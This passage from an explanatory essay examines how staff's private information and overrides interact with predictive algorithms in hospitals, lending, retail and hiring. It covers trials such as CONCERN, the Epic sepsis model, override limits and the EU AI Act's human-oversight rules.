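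The increase in intensive-care transfers is probably part of how the system worked, since doctors who see a yellow or red rating may transfer a patient before it is too late. But it also makes the count of deaths harder to interpret, because the main analysis counted only each patient's first bad event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and then died was counted as a transfer, not a death.

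The extra transfers can't easily explain the whole result. At the usual-care rate, the units with the rating would have had about 314 deaths instead of 181, and about 447 transfers instead of 505. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had later died, they would account for less than half of the difference of 133 deaths. This is only a rough check, since it doesn't adjust for differences between patients, and a comparison of all deaths would be more convincing.

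There are other reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive-care units, and the other group nine. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for time in intensive care, but the adjustment may be imperfect. Patients also moved between units, so some were in both groups during one stay. It is surprising that a colored icon would prevent a third of deaths, so other hospitals should repeat the trial.

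Nurses in both groups of the trial could notice the same things and chart them as usual. The main difference was that in one group, the rest of the team could see a summary of the nurses' concern. Some of the value of private information may therefore be lost because it never reaches the person who can act on it. The trial didn't include a group with a score based on vital signs, though, so it can't show that nurses' behavior was a better input than physical measurements. Part of the benefit could have come from getting an hourly reminder that a patient might be in danger, whatever the reminder was based on.

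### Notes and past overrides

Free-text notes can give a model much more detail than a checklist. In child protection, caseworkers' notes described family risks that a widely used risk score had missed. Language models also reduce the problem of rare facts. They can infer that a person with a broken leg probably won't go to the cinema, even if no past record mentions a broken leg. But if a fact is rare, the agency still can't use its own records to check whether the model gives it the right weight.

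A clinical note usually mixes observations with conclusions. "Pale and confused since noon" is close to a fact, while "probably septic" is closer to a complete forecast. A model that uses both can learn from what the nurse saw, but it can also just copy the diagnosis. Timing also matters, because a model trained on notes that doctors wrote after a patient collapsed will seem to predict the collapse, but those notes won't exist yet when a hospital needs the prediction.

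An algorithm can also use a person's decision as an input, even if the person doesn't explain it. Alur and colleagues found that doctors' decisions about gastrointestinal bleeding were informative even for patients just above and below the recommended cutoff for admission, where an extra opinion is most likely to change whether a patient is admitted.

Using the current doctor's decision is different from training a model on a log of past overrides. If two patients have identical records and the doctor overrides the algorithm for only one, a model that sees only the records can't learn to treat them differently. It can learn only how often doctors override the algorithm for patients with similar records, so it loses whatever the doctor noticed about the individual. The log is more useful for finding repeated mistakes in the algorithm's recommendations, or facts that the developers should start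 recording.

Even for those purposes, an override can be misleading. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that it may show the limits of the clinician's skill rather than a problem with the recommendation. Their example is a 67-year-old with heart failure, for whom guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor. These drugs reduce hospital stays for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts the algorithm's recommendation. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started a patient on the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts the recommendation because she accepts 95% of the algorithm's recommendations.

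A simple learning system would count two votes for the drug and one against, although only the experienced doctor evaluated the recommendation. If 35 of 50 clinicians lacked the confidence to prescribe the drug, the system might classify the drug as a bad choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They propose sorting overrides by cause and responding to each kind differently.

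| Reason for the override | What the developers should do |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something missing from the record | Add that kind of information to the inputs |
| The clinician has the same information but disagrees | Reconsider the recommendation |
| There is no time or staff to follow the recommendation now | Leave the override out of the training data |
| A local rule requires something else | Add the rule to the inputs |
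| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence | Offer support and keep recommending the treatment |

Their model also gives more weight to choices by capable clinicians. Let d be how much better the recommended treatment is than the clinician's alternative, and let β be larger for more capable clinicians. The chance that a clinician prefers the worse alternative is

1 / (1 + e^(βd)).

If d is 1, a capable clinician with a β of 3 will prefer the worse alternative about 5% of the time, while one with a β of 0.5 will do so 38% of the time. An override by the first clinician is therefore much stronger evidence against the recommendation. But the formula never puts the chance of overriding a good recommendation above 50%, so it can't by itself explain why 35 of 50 clinicians would override one. For that, the framework also needs its second model, which estimates what each clinician is able to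 do.

Estimating this may be difficult, because clinicians don't label their overrides. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist may lack confidence or may have noticed something worrying, and the log looks the same either way. A system that wrongly attributes the referral to inexperience would discard the private information it was meant to collect. Asking for a reason might help, although it is easier to write "the patient told me he has stopped taking his pills" than "I have never prescribed this." The researchers developed the framework at a company, Altitude, while trying to improve clinicians' skills in a working system, and they hadn't yet reported tests of its predictions.

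### When the algorithm repeats the doctor's suspicion

Hospital records contain many signs of what doctors think. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, and the order is in the record before the result. A model can learn that patients who get this test are at higher risk without using any measurement of their hearts.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well models could perform using only administrative data and actions that clinicians had started. They trained the models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. The fullest version used patients' demographic details, information available at admission, and charges from the first day in the hospital, which show what staff ordered and did.

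They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. Guessing gives 50%. The fullest model reached 89% for death in the hospital, 82% for a long stay and 71% for readmission within 30 days. Published results for models that use the full electronic record are similar. The comparison is approximate because the models were tested on different patients, and some charges reveal the illness directly. But it suggests that much of the accuracy of a model with thousands of medical inputs could come from what doctors had already worked out.

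Whether this is a problem depends on who uses the prediction. CONCERN is designed to pass nurses' suspicions on to doctors. A nurse who was already worried would learn very little from the same score. If a hospital buys a model to alert doctors to patients they haven't yet thought about, and the model depends on those doctors' orders, it will do badly when they most need it.

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is the clearest example. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on a widely used sepsis model from Epic, which makes hospital record software. Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83% for an early version, but an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found 63%. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that an early version had an AUC of 62% when they counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria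 for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC was 47%, no better than guessing.

The fall from 62% to 47% shows that the model gave little useful warning before staff had begun to respond, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions. Yang and colleagues point out that leaving out later predictions also changes which patients remain in the comparison and how many of them have sepsis. Early cases may also be harder to recognize.

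An updated version of the Epic model did much better in a 2026 study. Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92% in the full comparison, and from 80% to 90% when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. A model can therefore be accurate without relying on doctors' suspicions. Hospitals need to test each model at the stage of care where they plan to use it.

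A model that copies a doctor's suspicion adds no information and can make her estimate worse. Suppose 5% of patients on a ward have sepsis, but 20% of those for whom a doctor orders a certain test do. A doctor orders the test because she thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis. The order is an input to the model, which raises its own estimate from 5% to 20%. If the doctor treats this as independent evidence, she will multiply her odds by 4.75 and conclude that the chance is 54%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. Amin and colleagues describe this double-counting, and here the shared clue is the doctor's own decision.

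Removing test orders from the inputs won't fully solve the problem. A worried nurse also takes blood pressure more often, so the timing of ordinary measurements reveals suspicion too. The outcome may also depend on clinicians' decisions. The events used to train CONCERN included emergency calls and transfers to intensive care, which a nurse's concern can trigger, so CONCERN could partly have learned to predict what worried staff would do next. Its trial is more persuasive than its accuracy figures because deaths fell when staff could see the rating.

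Yang and colleagues propose that developers trace where each input comes from and test the model only on predictions made before the first recorded sign of suspicion, such as a note or a test order. A doctor may have been worried for hours before recording anything, so developers should repeat the test with several definitions of that first sign.

Yang and colleagues suggest a stricter test for a model meant to detect problems before staff do. For a patient who has had major pancreatic surgery, for example, independent reviewers would see only the observations, fluid drainage and laboratory results available by 6 a.m. on the third day. They would decide whether recovery was going as expected, without knowing what happened next. Repeating this at different times would let them estimate when the problem first became recognizable. If the model raised an alarm after that point but before the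 first sign that staff had noticed, that would be good evidence that it detected something staff had missed. The method would take a lot of expert time, and Yang and colleagues did not try it on patient data.

### When people change what they record

Signals based on people's habits can disappear when the habits change. Suppose 2% of patients will deteriorate in the next day, and nurses make extra checks on 60% of those patients and 10% of the others. A patient who gets an extra check then has about an 11% risk of deteriorating, compared with 2% for patients overall. If the hospital starts requiring the extra checks for everybody, a check no longer helps predict risk, even though the nurses still notice the same things.

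The score may also change nurses' habits. Nurses who trust a green rating might check a patient less often, which would help keep the rating green. A staff shortage could have a similar effect, because nurses with too many patients can't make extra visits to the ones who worry them. CONCERN's trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff, and still found a benefit. But Rossetti and colleagues caution that nursing practices may differ in other countries.

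People may also report strategically once they know that their reports affect the result. A nurse who wants a doctor to come sooner could make extra entries in the chart. A store manager who fears running out of stock could exaggerate every adjustment. If the manager always doubles the true figure, a regression will learn to halve the reported one. But it can't correct exaggeration that varies with the manager's mood or incentives, and a manager who discovers the discount may exaggerate more. Allegheny County hid the details of its tool from screeners to prevent this behavior.

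Concern for reputation gives people another reason to distort what they report. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers whose information is either better or worse than an algorithm's. The better-informed workers should sometimes override the algorithm, and the others should always follow it. Following it can therefore make a worker look less skilled, so workers may override it to protect their reputation. Managers could distort their adjustments for the same reason, because an honest manager would often report zero but may seem unnecessary if they do so every week.

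An employer could reduce this temptation by judging workers on how much their reports improve predictions over many cases, rather than on how often they disagree with the algorithm. That would again require good data on outcomes. It might also discourage them from reporting rare but serious concerns, because most of these turn out to be false alarms.

Privacy limits what an organization should record, even when the information would improve predictions. A remark that one screener would have forgotten, and that may be false, can remain in a family's file for years and raise the family's score after every later call. People may say less if they know a model will use their words, and many job applicants dropped out when they had to record an interview. CONCERN avoided some of these problems by using charts that nurses already kept, and ethics boards approved the trial without requiring individual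 patients' consent.

### Information that people can't easily describe

Some knowledge is hard to turn into an input. Forecasting researchers use the term soft information for cues that are hard to quantify, such as rumors, gossip and advice. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* notes that soft information is hard to study because it becomes less soft once an experimenter states it explicitly. In a 1998 experiment, business students received rumors about how a series of numbers would change. They made good use of correct rumors and quickly recognized incorrect ones. But somebody had already put each rumor into words, which is often the hardest part of turning such knowledge into an input.

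Writing an observation down can lose the detail that made it useful. A screener might hear a pause before a caller answers a question about bruises and record only that the caller "seemed unsure." People can instead give a numerical adjustment, or the algorithm can use their decision as an input. Neither method requires them to describe what they noticed, but both depend on their turning a vague impression into a judgment that predicts the outcome.

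Another approach is to have a language model ask the screener what the caller actually saw, how long ago it happened and who else was in the house. Unlike a fixed form, the model can follow up on an unexpected answer. It could also ask about the facts that would most change its prediction, so the screener wouldn't need to know which inputs the model already has. AI interviewers have already drawn useful information from job applicants this way.

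But people don't necessarily give a model the information it needs. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions drawn from ten medical situations and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, with choices ranging from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

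| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people who used a language model did no better than those who used other sources. The experiment is useful for studying private information because the participants had a written description containing everything the models needed, and the models did well when given that description directly.

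Some participants left out important symptoms when they described the situation, and some didn't use a correct suggestion that the model had made. Only the first is a failure to give the algorithm private information. The second would disappear if the model made the final decision, so the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is larger than the loss caused by incomplete descriptions.

The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Real patients might also describe their own symptoms more fully than symptoms they have only read about, though pain or fear could make their descriptions less clear. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, with a language model playing the user, but these simulations did not predict the problems real people had. A developer who tests a questioning system only on simulated users may therefore overestimate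 how much information it will get from real ones.

Professionals such as nurses and screeners should be better than the public at knowing which details matter, but they may be too selective. A screener who has already decided that a call isn't serious may mention only the facts that support that view, and a model that receives only those facts will probably reach the same conclusion. Questions from the model can help if they cover details that would point the other way. They can also create false information, because a screener who is asked "Did the caller sound frightened?" may report an impression that the question suggested.

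## Which limits on overrides keep the information and remove the mistakes?

Some private information will never reach the algorithm as an input, so an organization still has to decide how much authority to leave to its staff. It could allow overrides only in certain cases, limit how far staff can change the algorithm's number, give discretion only to staff whose past overrides worked out well, or require a reason that someone checks later. Few researchers have tested these limits directly, so the case for each rests partly on studies of discretion in general.

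### Allowing overrides only in some cases

If overrides help in some kinds of cases and do harm in others, an organization can allow them only where they help. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found this pattern at a car parts retailer. The retailer's tool flagged products that stores should stop stocking, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the company followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

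Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But the merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales, and worse on mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the tool has little sales history for a newer product, while a merchant may know that a popular car will soon need the part.

In most of the researchers' checks, the merchants gained roughly two to four times as much per store on a growing product as they lost on an older one. Their overrides still caused a loss overall, so growing products must have been a small share of the cases. Banning overrides would have prevented that loss but also these gains, whereas allowing overrides only for growing products should have kept the gains. The retailer didn't try that rule.

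The main difficulty is knowing which cases to leave to people. Many researchers suggest the ones where the algorithm is uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached this conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from showing people the prediction.

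But a case that is hard for an algorithm can be even harder for a person. In a randomized experiment in car lending, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but fell furthest behind on risky, complex ones, so reserving the hard cases for people would have been a mistake for that lender. An organization should choose which cases to leave to people based on the results of past overrides, not on how difficult the cases seem.

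An agency can also restrict overrides in only one direction. Allegheny County makes it harder to close a high-scoring report than to investigate a low-scoring one, which makes sense if the county thinks missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

### Giving recommendations only where people tend to err

A gentler approach leaves people free to override anything but changes when the algorithm gives a recommendation. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess propose this in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*. They assume that a recommendation can move people only toward what it recommends, so that

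final decision = the recommendation, if there is one and the person follows it; otherwise, the person's own choice.

A recommendation therefore matters only when it changes someone's decision. The designer should ask whether those changes are improvements, which is different from asking whether the recommendation is usually right. If people already handle a group of cases well, the designer can ignore that group and fit the recommendations to the others.

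McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type, labeled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

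The ordinary "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring every type except A. Most type-E applicants were good, but only because some were engineers, whom participants could recognize as good without help. Most of the others were bad, so the "complementary" algorithm recommended rejecting type E and otherwise made the same recommendations. Two further versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

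| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

Changing a single recommendation raised accuracy by more than five percentage points, even though always following the complementary algorithm would have been no more accurate than always following the predictive one. Participants who saw the complementary algorithm's recommendations beat the 76% accuracy that either a person or the algorithm could have achieved alone. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last version in the table, making only one mistake in 25, so real participants still left a lot of information unused.

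This was a favorable test, because participants could see how role and personality type related to ability, and the designers knew exactly what private information participants had. A hospital doesn't know what its doctors will notice. In such cases, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from the mistakes people make without help, assuming that people are more willing to take advice where they decide badly. That assumption may fail if, for example, emergency doctors who overreact to chest pain are very confident in their judgment.

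Withholding a recommendation may also make people less likely to disregard their private information under social pressure. Albright found that Kentucky judges changed their decisions in response to recommendations that contained no new information about the defendant. Where people's judgment is usually better than the algorithm's, it may be safer not to give them an official recommendation that they could follow to avoid blame.

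### Limiting the size of an override

When an algorithm sets a number, such as a price or a credit limit, an organization can cap how far anyone may change it. The cap limits the damage from a bad guess, but it also blocks the large changes that private information sometimes justifies.

In the earlier example of two products, an algorithm forecast sales of 100 units for each, and a manager raised both forecasts to 140. Actual sales were 160 and 100. Capping adjustments at 20 units would lower both of the manager's forecasts to 120. The manager's error on the second product would fall from 40 to 20, but the error on the first, where the manager knew about a festival, would rise from 20 to 40, leaving the total error at 60. A cap improves the average only if large adjustments tend to be worse than small ones.

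Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied a tool with such a range. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers that let business customers pay later, and they relied on a neural network to recommend a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, the company that ran the network gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the limit within bounds set by an undisclosed formula. It told them to use the slider to apply their expertise and private information.

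Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Total lending didn't change detectably, so the lenders seem to have divided credit better among customers.

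This is good evidence that discretion can add something to a modern model, but weak evidence for a cap, because no group had a slider with tighter bounds or none at all. Lenders without the slider also had some discretion, since many could depart from the recommendation with their managers' approval. They were already doing so before the slider was introduced, and over the whole study period loans differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The researchers hadn't registered their subgroups in advance, and one researcher served on the company's advisory board.

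Lenders were more likely to have written a comment about a customer when they had set a limit far from the model's. If the comments reflect real knowledge, the largest adjustments may be the best informed, which would be a reason to avoid tight caps.

Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, suggests a more flexible limit for hiring. In this theoretical model, the employer can sometimes do best by letting a manager hire anyone, as long as the average test score of those hired is high enough. Suppose a manager must hire ten people with an average of at least 70. To hire one person who scored 50, the manager has to find nine others who average about 72. The manager can still make a large exception, but it leaves less room for others, which should discourage exceptions based on a faint hunch.

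### Giving discretion to people with a good record

Some people's overrides are much better than others', as the bail judges showed, so an employer could give discretion only to those who use it well, but it would have to distinguish skill from luck.

Suppose every decision is yes or no and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Each override then either corrects a mistake by the algorithm or creates one, and a person helps if more than half of their overrides are right. If the true share is p, the number of overrides needed to show this is about

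n = ((1.64 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

This gives an 80% chance of recognizing a skilled person and a 5% chance of approving someone whose overrides are right only half the time. The last column assumes that people override 18% of recommendations, as the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did.

| Overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36 | about 200 |
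| 60% | 152 | about 840 |
| 55% | 613 | about 3,400 |

If outcomes are visible for only half of the overrides, the number of cases needed doubles. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each over three and a half years, which helps explain why Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably identify which individual judges were best.

Luck affects people's records even when every answer is known. In McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment, participants got an average of 78.1% of their 25 decisions right, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If they had all been equally skilled, chance alone could have produced a standard deviation of about 8 points. Luck could therefore account for up to 40% of the variance in their records, and some of the rest came from differences in the recommendations they saw.

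When many people are tested, some will pass by luck. Suppose 10 of 100 workers, about the same as the estimated share of judges who beat the algorithm, are right in 60% of their overrides, and the other 90 are right in half of theirs. After 152 overrides each, about eight of the skilled workers will pass the test, along with four or five of the others. More than a third of the workers given discretion would then have passed by luck. An employer can reduce that share by continuing to check their results.

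People may also protect their records by overriding only in easy cases. New staff have no record, so an employer could ask them to write down what they would have done but still follow the algorithm. That builds a record without risking bad overrides, although people may think less carefully when their answer has no effect.

### Asking for a reason and checking it later

An organization can also require anyone who overrides the algorithm to name a relevant fact that the algorithm didn't receive. If the score already uses convictions, a worker couldn't override it just because they think an old conviction should count for less. Workers need a list of the algorithm's inputs to know which facts qualify, and the list should also reduce double-counting.

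It is easier to audit a reason for overriding the algorithm than a person who overrides it, because many people give the same reason. Suppose ten loan officers each approve ten applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, always because the applicant has signed a contract with a new customer. The algorithm predicts that 30 of the 100 will default. If only 15 do, the contracts were useful information, because chance would rarely move the number by more than about nine. If 30 do, the officers should stop using that reason. One officer's ten overrides would have been too few to tell. A fact that passes the audit is also a good candidate for a new input to the algorithm.

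Some evidence links specific reasons to better overrides. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Their written comments covered such things as family support and explanations for a lawsuit. But the study compared loans and did not test what happens when a company starts requiring reasons.

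People can always write some reason for an override. One comment in Costello and colleagues' data records a borrower's message that began "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys." The researchers treat comments like this as valuable information, and they may be, but a borrower who won't repay can make the same promise. Only the later audit can show whether such promises predict repayment. Reasons for refusing a loan are harder to audit because of selective labels: a loan that was never made has no repayment record.

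A form also takes effort to fill in, so it may stop good overrides as well as bad ones. A nurse who senses that something is wrong but can't say what would have no valid reason to give. An employer could accept "I can't explain it" as a reason and audit those overrides like the others, which would show whether its staff's hunches are worth following.

### Reasons to keep broad discretion

An organization might reasonably accept lower average accuracy in return for other benefits of discretion. If a family or a job applicant thinks a decision is wrong, they can explain why to a person with the power to change it. That person, unlike an algorithm, can also be held responsible for the result.

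Algorithms sometimes fail in ways that any sensible person would notice. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automated pricing that set a textbook's price at $23 million, and an error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Failures like these may never appear in a study of ordinary cases. If a vendor's routine overrides lose £100 a day, overriding would break even by preventing one £100,000 loss every 1,000 days.

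People may also pursue legitimate goals that aren't built into the algorithm. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider had worse repayment than lenders without it, but their total orders also grew 68% more. The data don't show which customers placed the extra orders, but the lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. Under a model trained only to predict late payment, that would count as a mistake.

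Narrower powers could provide most of the benefits of broad discretion. An appeals officer can hear new facts without every front-line worker having discretion. A manager can be accountable for choosing the algorithm and its thresholds. Staff can be allowed to halt a sale at an absurd price but not to adjust ordinary prices. A company that wants more orders can make orders part of the algorithm's target. Broad discretion may not provide much accountability anyway if people follow the algorithm's recommendations to avoid blame.

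I find this reply convincing for appeals and unmeasured goals, but less so for failures that nobody has recognized. When Allegheny's tool was showing wrong scores, the screeners' authority to act on what they saw in each case helped. A stop button would have been useless, because no screener knew of a reason to press it. Narrow powers work best when a failure is obvious or when someone can reverse the decision before it does much harm.

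### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act protects people's power to override AI in uses it classifies as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, and to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation." These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate."

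For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing someone from a distance by their face, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

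Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be the front-line worker or overriding to be effortless, so requiring a reason or a supervisor's approval seems compatible with it. Banning all overrides in a whole class of cases seems harder to defend. The article also contains no test of whether overrides improve decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for concentrating on developers, when the design and setting of the work also cause people to rely too much on AI. It also points out that a duty to enable awareness of this over-reliance is hard to enforce.

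These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, partly because the technical standards developers would use to show compliance weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.
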